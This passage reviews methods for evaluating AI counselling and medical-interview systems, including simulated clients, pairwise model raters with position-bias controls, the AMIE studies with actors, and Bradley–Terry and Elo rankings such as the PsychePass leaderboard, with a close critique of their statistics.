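The criteria come from a textbook by Clara Hill, who divides helping into three stages. The client talks through thoughts and feelings during exploration, comes to see them differently during insight, and works out what to do with the helper during action. Madani and Srihari had GPT-4o read the chapters and propose dimensions, then merged duplicates and sent vague ones back to be rewritten. Annotators tested the draft on 50 pairs of conversations. Madani and Srihari reworded or dropped any dimension on which the annotators' kappa fell below 0.5, and nine dimensions remained.

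| Stage | Dimension | What the interviewer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Empathic understanding | Grasp and reflect how the client feels |
| Exploration | Emotional expression | Help the client voice and tolerate difficult feelings |
| Exploration | Thoughts and narratives | Draw out beliefs and personal stories with open questions and restatements |
| Insight | Trusting foundation | Build safety before offering interpretations |
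| Insight | Readiness for insight | Notice confusion or ambivalence, and hold back if the client isn't ready |
| Insight | Gentle challenges | Offer new perspectives tentatively |
| Action | Desired change | Establish exactly what the client wants to change |
| Action | Readiness and collaboration | Check motivation and plan together with the client |
| Action | Options | Generate several ideas and weigh them against the client's values and needs |

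### 375 pairs from 25 clients

GPT-4o also wrote the 25 client profiles. For each one, a program picked one of about 50 problems, such as eviction or a missed promotion, and GPT-4o added an age, a job, a family situation and a few life events. The program then drew traits at random from lists covering personality, habits of thought, attitude to the therapist and ways of coping. GPT-4o combined everything into one profile and checked it for contradictions.

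The check wasn't strict. A sample profile describes a client who is outgoing, open about feelings and calm under stress, but also emotionally shut down and quick to react to perceived slights. Two interviewers given this profile could face quite different clients, depending on which traits GPT-4o acts out.

Each of the three models conducted interviews with and without Hill's guidelines in its instructions, which makes six interviewers. They form 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs, so 25 clients yield 375 transcript pairs. This takes only 150 sessions because each session is compared with the other five with the same client, but a session that goes badly by chance then affects five comparisons.

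GPT-4o played the client, and a session lasted at most 20 turns. An interviewer has to get through Hill's three stages in that time to do well on all nine dimensions. Madani and Srihari trained a small classifier on 1,000 dialogues to recognise closing remarks and end the session there, to avoid final turns of thanks and goodbyes.

### Two readings for each verdict

The rater was o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. For each dimension, it received both transcripts and the dimension's definition, reasoned about them, and answered A, B or tie. It then judged the pair again with the transcripts in the opposite order. If the two answers differed, Madani and Srihari recorded a tie. With 375 pairs, nine dimensions and two orders, this comes to 6,750 judgements.

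The *swap-and-tie rule* guards against position bias, which varies in strength between raters. If the rater picks A's transcript in both orders, A wins. If it picks the first transcript both times, it has chosen A once and B once, so the result is a tie.

A little algebra shows what the rule achieves. Let *p* be the chance that the rater picks A when A's transcript comes first, and *q* the chance that it picks A when A's comes second. Suppose that the rater never answers "tie" itself and that its two readings are independent. A win in both orders counts 1 and a split counts ½, so A's expected score is

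*pq* + ½[*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*] = (*p* + *q*) / 2

Suppose a rater without position bias would pick A 60% of the time, and that the bias adds 30 percentage points for whichever transcript comes first. The rater then picks A with probability *p* = 0.9 when A comes first and *q* = 0.3 when it comes second. A single reading would make A look far better or far worse than B, depending on the order. With both readings, A's expected score is (0.9 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.6, the same as without the bias.

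The drawback is a large number of ties. In this example A wins 27% of comparisons, B wins 7%, and 66% are ties. Even without any position bias, 48% would be ties, because a rater that picks A 60% of the time will often give different verdicts on the same pair. Madani and Srihari ran o1-mini at a setting that makes its answers partly random, so some of its verdicts probably changed for that reason alone. A tie may therefore mean that the two interviews were equally good, that the rater favours a position, or that its verdicts vary at random, and it scores ½ in each case.

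### From verdicts to a winner

For each client, interviewer A's score on a stage is the average over the stage's three dimensions:

*S* = (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃) / 3

Each *w* is 1 if A wins on that dimension, ½ for a tie and 0 if B wins. A wins that stage if the average of *S* over all clients is above ½. In this invented example, A and B have each interviewed three clients, and the rater has judged them on exploration.

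| Client | Empathic understanding | Emotional expression | Thoughts and narratives | A's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus driver | 1 | 1 | ½ | 0.83 |
| Widower | ½ | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Student | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0.33 |
| Average | | | | 0.56 |

A wins exploration by 0.56 to 0.44. If the rater had preferred B's empathy with the widower instead of calling a tie, the average would have been 0.50 and the stage would have been a draw. ESC-Judge has no minimum margin, so A wins with an average of 0.51 just as it does with 0.95. Two equally good interviewers will seldom average exactly 0.50, so ESC-Judge will usually declare one of them the winner.

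Madani and Srihari kept the three stages separate, since an overall score wouldn't show that an interviewer explores well but advises badly. Interviewers with Hill's guidelines beat those without them in all three stages. The gap was smallest for action, presumably because language models readily give advice without being told to. In one example, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and the guidelines beat a GPT-4o model without them on exploration.

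The rater detected a difference that the researchers had deliberately created, which is a useful check on the method. But the guidelines and the criteria come from the same book, so a win shows only how well an interviewer fits the theory, as with Evoke-Sim.

### Agreement with two annotators

Madani and Srihari had two PhD-level annotators judge 100 randomly chosen transcript pairs on the same nine dimensions. They left out ties and counted how often the rater and the annotators chose the same winner, both for single verdicts and after combining verdicts with the scoring formula.

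| Stage | Match rate, single verdicts | Match rate, combined verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 88% of 230 | 86% of 28 |
| Insight | 73% of 242 | 83% of 29 |
| Action | 74% of 322 | 85% of 27 |

The study's headline figures, 83% to 86%, are the combined ones. The abstract gives 85% for exploration and 86% for action, but the results section and the underlying table give 86% for exploration and 85% for action. The abstract of the version that Madani and Srihari published at a conference in November 2025 has the same reversal.

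The small number of cases matters more than this slip. For exploration, the rater matched the annotators in 24 of 28 cases, and the 95% interval around that share runs from about 0.69 to 0.94. The totals suggest that each case is one annotator's overall preference between two interviewers, averaged over several clients, since fifteen pairs of interviewers and two annotators make 30. If so, the headline figures describe how often the rater and annotators prefer the same interviewer overall. Agreement on single verdicts is more relevant to whether a verdict on one pair of transcripts can be trusted, and it was about ten points lower for insight and action.

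Agreement also varied by dimension. It was 91% for empathic understanding and 86% for the other two exploration dimensions, but only 58% (41 of 71) for readiness for insight, which is statistically compatible with a coin flip. Readiness for insight may be harder to judge because a good interviewer sometimes shows it by leaving something unsaid.

Several features of the test made agreement easier. Leaving out ties removed many comparisons about which the rater or the annotators were unsure, and the pilot had already dropped dimensions on which people disagreed. In 9 of the 15 pairs of interviewers, one had Hill's guidelines and the other didn't. A rater that could recognise only the effects of the guidelines would agree with the annotators on many of these. Whether the rater's reliability is "human-level", as Madani and Srihari call it, depends on how often the two annotators agreed with each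 other, which the match rates don't show.

### One profile, two conversations

In the example with the small Llama model, both interviewers open with the same greeting to a doctoral student who is struggling to combine research with family life. The student's first replies differ in wording because GPT-4o, which also plays the student, chooses its words partly at random. The GPT-4o interviewer soon offers a list of tips about priorities, boundaries and self-care, and the student thanks it and agrees that clearer boundaries would help. The Llama interviewer asks what it is like to feel guilty about the family, and the student describes a wave of anxiety. After seven turns, the student is discussing time management with GPT-4o and guilt with Llama.

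The rater therefore has to compare two whole conversations rather than replies to a particular remark, because after the opening the clients no longer make the same remarks. Much of the difference between the conversations is what the comparison is meant to detect, since an interviewer who gets a client to talk about guilt deserves credit for it. But the transcripts can also differ because the client improvises, so Madani and Srihari can't be quite right to say that the interviewers' strategies are the sole cause. If one simulated bus driver mentions her father's death without being asked, her interviewer gets an opportunity for empathy that the other interviewer never had.

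One way to measure the effect of luck is to have the same interviewer talk to the same client twice and ask the rater to compare the two transcripts. The interviewer's skill is the same in both sessions, so verdicts other than ties show how much chance differences between sessions can sway the rater. Averaging over many clients reduces this noise in the overall result but doesn't make any single verdict more trustworthy.

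Chatbot researchers faced the same choice between comparing replies and comparing conversations before large language models were common. Comparing single replies is quick, but a rater who sees only one reply can't tell that a chatbot keeps repeating itself. *ACUTE-EVAL* (2019) therefore introduced pairwise comparison of whole dialogues. In another method, a person chats and chooses between two models' replies after each message. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) compared these methods, along with ones that rate a single model, and found that each worked in some settings and failed in others. Choosing after every message was good at showing how a model's performance changed during a conversation.

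### Keeping the client's replies fixed

The obvious way to stop the two clients from saying different things is to give them the same words. In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models*, Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026) did this with written transcripts of motivational interviews about substance use, partly because simulated clients tend to be too agreeable.

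Their program kept the first two turns of each transcript and all of the client's words, and replaced the interviewer's remaining lines one at a time. For each line, the program gave the model the original conversation up to that point, and the model wrote a new reply. This input never included the model's earlier replies.

The team tested ten models on 96 handcrafted transcripts based on training videos and remembered clinical conversations. A psychiatrist wrote the human interviewer's lines for these transcripts, with no time limit. The team then tested the best three models on 34 transcripts of real sessions with patients at an addiction clinic in India. Two trained coders scored the results using the MITI manual, without knowing who had written the interviewer's lines.

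| Measure on the 34 real transcripts | Psychiatrist | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Complex reflections, as a share of all reflections | 39% | 96% or more |
| Reflections per question | 1.2 | More than 2.8 |
| Median words per reply | 7 | 27 to 46 |

Jha and colleagues combined the MITI measures into a ranking that penalised long replies. On the real transcripts, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first 26 times and the psychiatrist 7 times. On the handcrafted ones, the psychiatrist had had time to think and did about as well as the best models. Jha and colleagues caution that the models' lead may be partly an artefact of the coding. A complex reflection always counts under the MITI, but "yeah" earns no credit, even when it is the most natural and helpful thing an interviewer can say.

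They also tested whether experts could recognise the models. Two other psychiatrists read the 96 handcrafted conversations in three versions, with the interviewer's lines written by a human, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemma 3. The psychiatrists were right in 56% of their 576 guesses. Guessing at random, but answering "model" as often as they did, would have scored about 52%, and answering "model" every time would have scored 67%, since they knew that two thirds of the versions came from a model. They answered "model" for 57% of Gemini's versions, 60% of Gemma's and 51% of the human ones, and they agreed little with each other (kappa 0.11). This is encouraging for blind comparisons, because raters who can't recognise a model can't favour or penalise it for being one. But the human lines in this test were a psychiatrist's polished writing, and she might be easier to tell from a model in a live session,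 where the typical reply was seven words long.

Fixed replies can also take on a meaning the patient did not intend. In one real session, a patient says his father used to drink his liquor straight. The psychiatrist asks, "No dilution?", and the patient answers, "No, nothing." One model instead remarks that the experience drew a clear line for the patient about drinking. The patient's reply is still "No, nothing", which now seems to reject the remark.

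More importantly, the design removes the interviewer's influence on the client. In a fixed transcript, the bus driver mentions her father's death at the same point whether the interviewer has earned her trust, ignored her or lectured her about lung cancer. The test can't show which interviewer would have reached the subject, how either would recover from a mistake, or when either would end the session. It can't fairly test for repetition either, because a model that can't see its earlier replies can't avoid repeating them. Jha and colleagues say that they evaluated individual turns in context and not a full conversation.

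*Controllable User Simulation* (2026) notes that recorded conversations are often unsuitable for testing new systems, and gives this as a reason for simulating the user. It also notes that a simulated client can have the same fault. Developers often train simulators on recorded conversations labelled afterwards, for instance as ending with a frustrated user. Such a label partly reflects the system in the original conversation, so a client trained this way may become frustrated with a new interviewer that has given it no reason to. The remedies include setting the client's characteristics before the conversation begins, or adjusting them step by step as it unfolds.

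Branching from a shared opening is a compromise between fixed replies and separate sessions. DIVERT, the method in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026), does this with simulated conversations, branching at points where a different user message is likely to change what the tested system does. This is meant to cover more situations without generating the same opening repeatedly. A comparison of interviewers could share a conversation up to the moment when the bus driver says that a cigarette is the only break she gets, then let each interviewer continue from there. The rater could compare their replies to the same words and then see what each reply led to. However, both interviewers would start with rapport that neither had built.

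### The same case with a human actor

The best-known comparison that used human clients tested AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), Google's system for diagnostic conversations. In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI*, Tu, Palepu and colleagues (2024) had actors play 149 medical cases in a text chat. For each case, the actor had one consultation with AMIE and one with a primary care physician, without being told which was which. Twenty physicians and twenty actors took part, half of them in India and half in Canada.

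A human actor who plays a case twice remembers the first conversation and may volunteer more or grow bored in the second. A simulated client that starts each session afresh doesn't have this problem. Tu and colleagues counterbalanced the order effect by randomising whether AMIE or the physician went first, so that neither regularly benefited from it. A specialist then assessed both consultations for a case, also in random order and without knowing who had conducted them.

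The specialists gave marks on scales and didn't choose a winner. The analysis paired the marks by taking the difference between the two within each case, so a difficult case counted against neither side. AMIE did better on 28 of 32 measures according to the specialists and on 24 of 26 according to the actors. The journal version, *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), had 159 cases with three specialists for each, and the totals rose to 30 of 32 and 25 of 26.

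AMIE made more accurate diagnoses than the physicians, but it could have done so by asking better questions or by drawing better conclusions from the answers. To separate these explanations, Tu and colleagues had AMIE make diagnoses from the transcripts of the physicians' consultations. It was about as accurate as with its own transcripts. In both sets of transcripts, the first ten turns contained enough information for an accurate diagnosis. AMIE therefore seems to have obtained about as much useful information as the physicians but interpreted it better. A rater who saw only the final diagnoses could easily have credited AMIE with better interviewing.

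The physicians were also at a disadvantage because they were used to talking to patients in person, by telephone or by video, and had only two practice sessions with the text chat. AMIE wrote much longer replies than they did, and Tu and colleagues suggest that this may have made it seem more attentive and contributed to its higher marks for empathy.

### What later AMIE studies changed

Google's researchers have since made the comparison more like clinical work. *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) extended AMIE to images that patients share in the chat. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Saab, Stutz and colleagues, 2026) moved from single consultations to care over several visits. The 2026 study compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians on 100 cases, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate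 their potential for patient management*.

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) separated taking a history from giving advice. Each actor played the same case three times, once each for a version of AMIE, a physician, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The interviewers could not offer a diagnosis or treatment during the conversation, and a supervising physician decided on those afterwards. Each of the 60 cases came with ten warning signs that a good interviewer should ask about. AMIE covered 64% of them, and the two groups of clinicians covered 40% and 52%. This coverage measures interviewing more directly than diagnostic accuracy does. However, the clinicians weren't used to these restrictions, and Vedadi and colleagues think the study probably underestimates them.

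*Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaced the text chat with live video for 100 new cases. AMIE and ten physicians could see and hear the patient, but the physicians kept their own cameras off because AMIE had no face. A separate group of AMIE consultations used text. Other physicians marked every consultation against a 20-point checklist written for the case. AMIE scored 83% by video and 75% by text, compared with 68% for the ten physicians. On history taking alone, the gap between AMIE by video and the ten physicians was smaller, at 86% to 78%.

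Physicians who watched the recordings rated AMIE's empathy higher than the human physicians', at 82% to 71%. The actors who had been in the conversations saw no clear difference in empathy. They leaned towards the human physicians for building rapport and partnership, though by margins small enough to be due to chance. In the text studies, actors had preferred AMIE on nearly everything, and a plausible reason for the change is that the physicians could now speak. The disagreement between actors and observers matters for comparisons like ESC-Judge, where the rater is always an observer and may see empathy in a transcript that the client did not feel.

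The move to video weakened the blinding because AMIE's synthetic voice sounded different from a human one. Turning off the cameras also kept the physicians from using eye contact and facial expressions, which normally help with rapport.

Nagda and colleagues also used simulated patients and model raters, but only while developing AMIE. On the same 20 cases, the raters gave the full version 87% and a version without its planning and perception components 71%. Because the simulated patients behaved slightly differently from run to run and the model raters weren't fully consistent, Nagda and colleagues used the scores to judge whether a change was an improvement. They say the scores can't replace a randomised study with actors and clinicians.

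AMIE has also interviewed real patients, but without a matching interview by a physician. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients of a Boston clinic chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched each chat live, ready to stop it if the patient was at risk, but never had to. The patients' clinicians received the transcript before the appointment, so their consultations built on AMIE's and can't serve as an independent comparison.

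Brodeur and colleagues could make blind comparisons only of the diagnoses and treatment plans. AMIE's diagnoses were similar in quality to the clinicians', but the clinicians' plans were more practical and more cost-effective. The study excluded patients seeking help with their mental health because earlier simulations hadn't validated AMIE for psychiatric problems.

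## Turning many verdicts into a ranking

ESC-Judge compared six interviewers in all 15 possible pairs and picked a winner for each pair. With more interviewers, a list of winners becomes hard to use, and counting wins is unfair unless every interviewer faced the same opponents. Researchers therefore usually convert the verdicts into one rating per interviewer.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced the standard formula in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. As Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) set it out in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, each competitor *i* has a positive strength π*ᵢ*, and

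P(*i* beats *j*) = π*ᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*)

An interviewer with strength 2 beats one with strength 1 two times in three. Strengths of 20 and 10 would give the same result, because only the ratio matters.

To estimate the strengths, a program looks for the values that make the observed verdicts most probable. If *wᵢⱼ* is the number of times *i* beat *j*, the quantity to maximise is the likelihood

*L* = ∏ P(*i* beats *j*)^*wᵢⱼ*

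where the product runs over every *i* and *j*. Programs usually work with its logarithm, which is the sum of *wᵢⱼ* × ln P(*i* beats *j*).

In an invented example, interviewer A beats B in 20 of 30 comparisons, and B beats C in 20 of 30. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit these results exactly and predict that A would beat C 80% of the time, although A and C have not yet been compared. When they are, A wins only 21 of 30. No set of strengths can match all three results, so the program returns a compromise of 2.84, 1.68 and 1.

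| Pair | Observed | Predicted by 4 : 2 : 1 | Predicted by the best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 67% | 67% | 63% |
| B beats C | 67% | 67% | 63% |
| A beats C | 70% | 80% | 74% |

The full set of verdicts is about 1.7 times as probable under the best fit as under 4 : 2 : 1. The best fit also matches each interviewer's total number of wins. For example, A won 41 comparisons, and the fitted probabilities predict 30 × 0.627 + 30 × 0.739, which rounds to 41.

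Most leaderboards put strengths on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) gives the usual conversion:

rating = 1500 + (400 / ln 10) × ln π

If the strengths are first scaled so that B's is 1, the three ratings are 1,591, 1,500 and 1,409. The 1,500 is arbitrary, and only the gaps mean anything. A gap of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one, and in general

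P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

The method can't give a finite strength to an interviewer that wins every comparison. A higher strength always fits the results slightly better, so the estimate grows without limit. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* prevents this by subtracting a small penalty for extreme strengths. In *What Proves You Wrong*, where models competed at writing research proposals, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) decided in advance to rely only on the order of the models in such cases.

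### Elo updating and the order of matches

Chess federations can't wait until all games are over, so they update ratings after each one. The original Elo system does the same:

new rating = old rating + *K* × (*S* − *E*)

*S* is the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), *E* is the win probability implied by the current ratings, and *K* scales the rating change. If *K* is 32 and two interviewers have equal ratings, the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16, while a win by a lower-rated interviewer earns more than 16.

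Ratings that are updated after each verdict depend on the order of the verdicts. Suppose A and B start level and each wins ten of twenty comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model rates them equal. If A's ten wins all come first, sequential updating with a *K* of 32 puts B ahead by about 130 points, which implies that B would win 68% of the time. If B's wins come first, A ends up ahead by the same margin. Giving later results more weight makes sense for chess players, whose recent games are the best guide to their current form, but a fixed language model doesn't change between comparisons.

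Shuffling the verdicts and averaging the results over many orders removes most of the effect of order. *Elo Uncovered* (2023) tested this with 1,000 simulated matches between two models. A smaller *K* also reduces the effect. *MedArena* (2026), a ranking of models by clinicians' preferences, used a *K* of 4 and, as an alternative to Elo, fitted a Bradley–Terry model to all the verdicts at once.

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) used sequential Elo on a large scale in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*. Each of 968 people offered support in three short text chats with GPT-4o, which played someone who had, for example, lost a job or a parent. Elo was used to rank the conversations. GPT-4o also acted as the judge. It read two conversations about the same trouble and chose the one that would make the troubled person feel more heard, and ties were not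 allowed. It gave 10,000 verdicts on each of five troubles, or 50,000 in all. Every conversation started with a rating of 1,000, and *K* was 32.

If all 2,904 conversations took part, each had about 34 comparisons. With a *K* of 32 and evenly matched opponents, a verdict loses about half its influence over the next 15 comparisons, so the final ratings depended heavily on the last few dozen verdicts. The ratings still matched human preferences well. Kumar and colleagues had 150 people each choose the better conversation in ten pairs, and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the choices. The rank correlation between the human and Elo rankings was 0.85, where 1 means identical order. The sampled conversations ranged from the worst tenth to the best, and people can agree more easily on how to rank such a wide range than a handful of good interviewers.

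The same mathematics can also rate how difficult a comparison is. In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted a flaw in one of two conversations and asked 21 model raters to find it. A rater "won" if it named the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. Otherwise, the pair of conversations won. The fit gave each rater a skill rating and each pair a difficulty rating. Human checkers found that many of the most difficult pairs had doubtful labels.

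### PsychePass: clients with a timetable

Chen, Wan and colleagues (2026) applied these methods to counselling in *PsychePass*, which ranks twelve interviewer models. They used anonymised material from a Chinese counselling platform to write 100 client profiles of school students aged 13 to 17. One is a 14-year-old perfectionist who keeps forgetting to thank the classmates who help her and then blames herself. A ByteDance role-play model acted all the clients in Chinese.

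A script takes each client through five stages: building rapport, noticing patterns, exploring the central conflict and any trauma, trying out new behaviour, and reviewing the session. Before each turn, a program gives the client model a topic, an emotion and memories to draw on, and a way of speaking. Many turns test a particular skill.

| What the client does | What the turn tests |
|---|---|
| Wishes she could talk face to face with her dead father | Whether the interviewer uses a suitable technique, such as having her address an empty chair |
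| Mentions stockpiling pills | Recognising a crisis and planning for safety |
| Asks the counsellor to meet for coffee | Keeping professional boundaries |
| Refers back to a conflict with her brother | Remembering what she said earlier |

The script covers 40 turns. Four more turns are empty, which gives the interviewer a chance to move the session forward by itself.

The twelve dimensions fall into three groups. Empathy, discernment (noticing unspoken needs) and engagement concern the relationship. Skill, suggestion, reframing, progression and trauma concern technique, and crisis, ethics, diversity and memory concern reliability. Diversity means varied wording, measured by a formula that counts distinct word sequences. The rater considers empathy and engagement over the whole session, and most other dimensions at the turns that test them.

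The script guarantees that every interviewer faces a crisis, which might never come up in a free conversation. But it also fixes when each stage begins. The perfectionist's trauma stage starts at turn 11, whether or not the interviewer has earned her trust. An interviewer that is good at earning trust gets little benefit from it, much as in the tests with fixed client replies. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a client who leads the conversation may limit what the test can show about an interviewer's ability to lead.

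### A Swiss tournament

Comparing every pair of the twelve models would take 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 matches per client. Chen and colleagues instead used a Swiss tournament, another idea from chess. After the first round, each model is paired with one that has a similar record. The tournament has four rounds of six matches, so it takes 24 matches instead of 66.

Some matches can be left out because the Bradley–Terry model can compare two language models through their common opponents. The omitted matches also tend to be the least informative, since a few verdicts are enough to show that the best model beats the worst.

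The model rater, DeepSeek-R1, judged each match twice with the models' positions swapped, and read the two sessions in alternating stages to reduce position bias. With 24 matches, 100 clients and two readings, it made 4,800 comparisons of transcript pairs. Each comparison covered twelve dimensions, which gives 57,600 verdicts, but they all come from 1,200 interviews.

In a trial with six models, the Swiss format needed 600 comparisons per model and a full round-robin needed 1,000, but the final ratings didn't differ significantly. The difference in comparisons grows with the number of models. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related shortcut for adding a new model to an existing ranking. The new model is compared with opponents progressively closer to its own level, as in a binary search, so it needs about five opponents in a field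 of twenty.

### The leaderboard

| Model | Type | Rating | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | General | 143 | 82.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | General | 138 | 75.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | General | 134 | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | General | 126 | 69.7% |
| GLM-4.6 | General | 114 | 55.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | General | 104 | 50.4% |
| PsyLLM | Counselling | 90 | 46.2% |
| SoulChat2.0 | Counselling | 89 | 45.6% |
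| Crispers-14B | Counselling | 85 | 43.7% |
| PsycoLLM | Counselling | 67 | 26.8% |
| Psyche-R1 | Counselling | 61 | 20.9% |
| EmoLLM V3.0 | Counselling | 44 | 4.8% |

All six general models ranked above all six models built for counselling or psychology. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the specialised models' weaker reasoning, knowledge and ability to follow instructions. The prompts may also have affected the ranking, because the general models received a short prompt asking for replies of about 100 words, while specialised models that had their own prompts kept them.

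The ranking depends on which dimensions are compared. On empathy alone, PsyLLM, the specialised model, scored 139 and beat GPT-5.2, the overall winner, which scored 131. But PsyLLM scored only 73 on progression and 23 on diversity, so it often failed to move the session forward and repeated itself.

### Ratings that don't match the win rates

A published rating is easy to test against the formula behind it. Chen and colleagues give the standard one, in which 400 points mean odds of ten to one. GPT-5.2 and EmoLLM are 99 points apart, so GPT-5.2 should beat EmoLLM with probability

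1 / (1 + 10^(−99/400)) = 0.64

By the same formula, EmoLLM should win 36% of comparisons with GPT-5.2 and 48% with Psyche-R1, the model closest to it in rating. Its overall win rate should therefore fall between these figures, whichever models it was compared with. But it won only 4.8%, which would put its rating about 520 points below that of a typical opponent. GPT-5.2 should have won between 51% and 64% of its comparisons, but it won 82%.

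Ties can't explain the difference, because they made up less than 5% of verdicts on most dimensions. Neither the paper nor its appendix explains it. The fitting program may have stopped too early. It starts every model at 100 and adjusts the ratings in small steps, so stopping partway would leave the ratings in roughly the right order but too close together. The win rates put the twelve models in the same order, so readers can use the ranking, but the point gaps can't be reliably converted into chances of winning.

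### Two counsellors check the verdicts

Chen and colleagues asked two professional counsellors, each with more than 1,000 hours of experience, to judge 30 of the matches. They judged each match on four randomly chosen dimensions, so each counsellor made 120 judgements. "Strong" models are those in the top half of the leaderboard.

| Match | Kappa, rater and first counsellor | Kappa, rater and second counsellor | Kappa, between counsellors |
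|---|---|---|---|
| Strong against weak | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Weak against weak | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Strong against strong | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.85 |

Agreement is almost perfect when the choice is obvious but lowest when both models are strong, which is when someone choosing an interviewer most needs the verdict. The counsellors still agreed well with each other on those matches, so the difficulty of the comparison can't fully explain the model rater's lower agreement. If the three kinds of match were equally common, each kappa is based on ten matches, too few for a precise estimate.

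### How certain a ranking is

The 57,600 verdicts come in groups, so the margins of error are wider than they would be if every verdict were independent. DeepSeek-R1 gave all twelve verdicts on a transcript pair in one reading, and if an interviewer suited a particular client, it probably gained on several dimensions and against several opponents. Each interviewer's session with a client was also used in all four of its matches for that client. A hundred verdicts on one client therefore give much less information than one verdict on each of a hundred clients.

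A standard formula gives a sense of the loss. If there are *m* verdicts per client and any two of them have correlation ρ, then *N* verdicts are worth only

*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose that two models meet on all 100 clients, with two readings and twelve dimensions, which makes 2,400 verdicts or 24 per client. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth 192, and the true margin of error is about 3.5 times what a simple count suggests. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found differences of up to three times on real tests of language models in which questions came in groups.

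The usual remedy is to resample clients. A program draws 100 clients at random from the original 100, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps every verdict on each client it draws, refits the ratings, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of a model's ratings form its interval, and the share of repetitions in which model A ranks above model B shows how secure their order is. Resampling single verdicts would separate verdicts on the same client and make the ranking look more certain than it is.

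Wang and colleagues compared research proposals from four models, each of which wrote one proposal for each of 200 sets of papers. This gave 1,200 pairs. Resampling sets of papers made the intervals 11–27% wider than resampling pairs, but the ranking was the same in all 10,000 repetitions. The increase was modest partly because each set contributed only six results. Wang and colleagues had already combined the two presentation orders of each pair into one result, because counting them separately would have made the sample look twice as large.

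The PsychePass leaderboard has no confidence intervals. Gemini 3 Pro won 75.5% of its comparisons and Claude Opus 4.5 won 75.0%. Each figure comes from 800 overall readings but only 100 clients. The standard error would be about 1.5 percentage points if the readings were independent, and 4.3 if all the readings on a client always agreed. Half a point is too small a difference to separate the two models in either case. Resampling also can't show how the models would rank with a different kind of client, and a ranking based on teenagers may not hold for the 47-year-old bus driver.

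### What to do with ties

The basic Bradley–Terry formula does not account for ties. The simplest solution is to count a tie as half a win for each side, as ESC-Judge does. Another is to leave ties out. The choice can change the score substantially. In the example of the swap-and-tie rule, A won 27% of comparisons, lost 7% and tied the rest. Counting ties as half-wins gives A a score of 60%, but leaving them out gives 27 / 34, or 79%.

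Wang and colleagues' results show the same effect on a smaller scale. GPT-5.2 beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 90 comparisons and lost 38, and in another 72 the rater called a tie or changed its verdict when the order changed. GPT-5.2's score is 63% if those 72 count as half-wins and 70% if they are left out. Wang and colleagues describe fitting the strengths to the stable verdicts alone, but the published strengths imply 63%. The ranking stayed the same when they counted all 250 unstable comparisons in the study as ties. When they assigned those comparisons in the way most damaging to the ranking, the top two models still finished above the bottom two, but the order within each pair could change.

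A third approach gives ties their own probability. In a version that Roger Davidson proposed in 1970,

P(tie) = ν√(π*ᵢ*π*ⱼ*) / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ* + ν√(π*ᵢ*π*ⱼ*))

where ν is a number estimated from the data that shows how readily the rater calls ties. If ν is 1, two equal interviewers tie a third of the time, and the figure falls to 19% if one is 16 times as strong as the other. An older version, by Rao and Kupper, assumes that the rater calls a tie whenever the difference it perceives is below some threshold.

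Both versions treat a tie as evidence that two interviewers are close, whereas counting it as half a win for each does so only indirectly. However, using the same ν for all pairs may be too simple. When Ameli and colleagues applied both versions to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' replies, the errors on ties exceeded 10%. Letting the tendency to tie differ between pairs of models made these errors about a hundred times smaller.

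### Preference cycles

A ranking assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, A will beat C. Even a careful rater can break this rule if it ranks three interviewers on three dimensions and, when comparing two of them, prefers the one that wins on more dimensions.

| Dimension | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | A | B | C |
| Exploration | B | C | A |
| Options | C | A | B |

A beats B on empathy and options, B beats C on empathy and exploration, and C beats A on exploration and options. With a *preference cycle* like this, the Bradley–Terry model would give all three the same rating, as if the rater couldn't tell them apart, even though it clearly prefers one in every pair.

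Xu and colleagues looked for cycles in verdicts on single replies to instructions. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among three models were inconsistent on 4% of instructions when the models differed clearly in quality, and on 8% when they were similar. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was inconsistent on 21–23%, whichever models it compared. Position bias was one cause, but some cycles remained even where presentation order did not affect GPT-4-Turbo's preferences.

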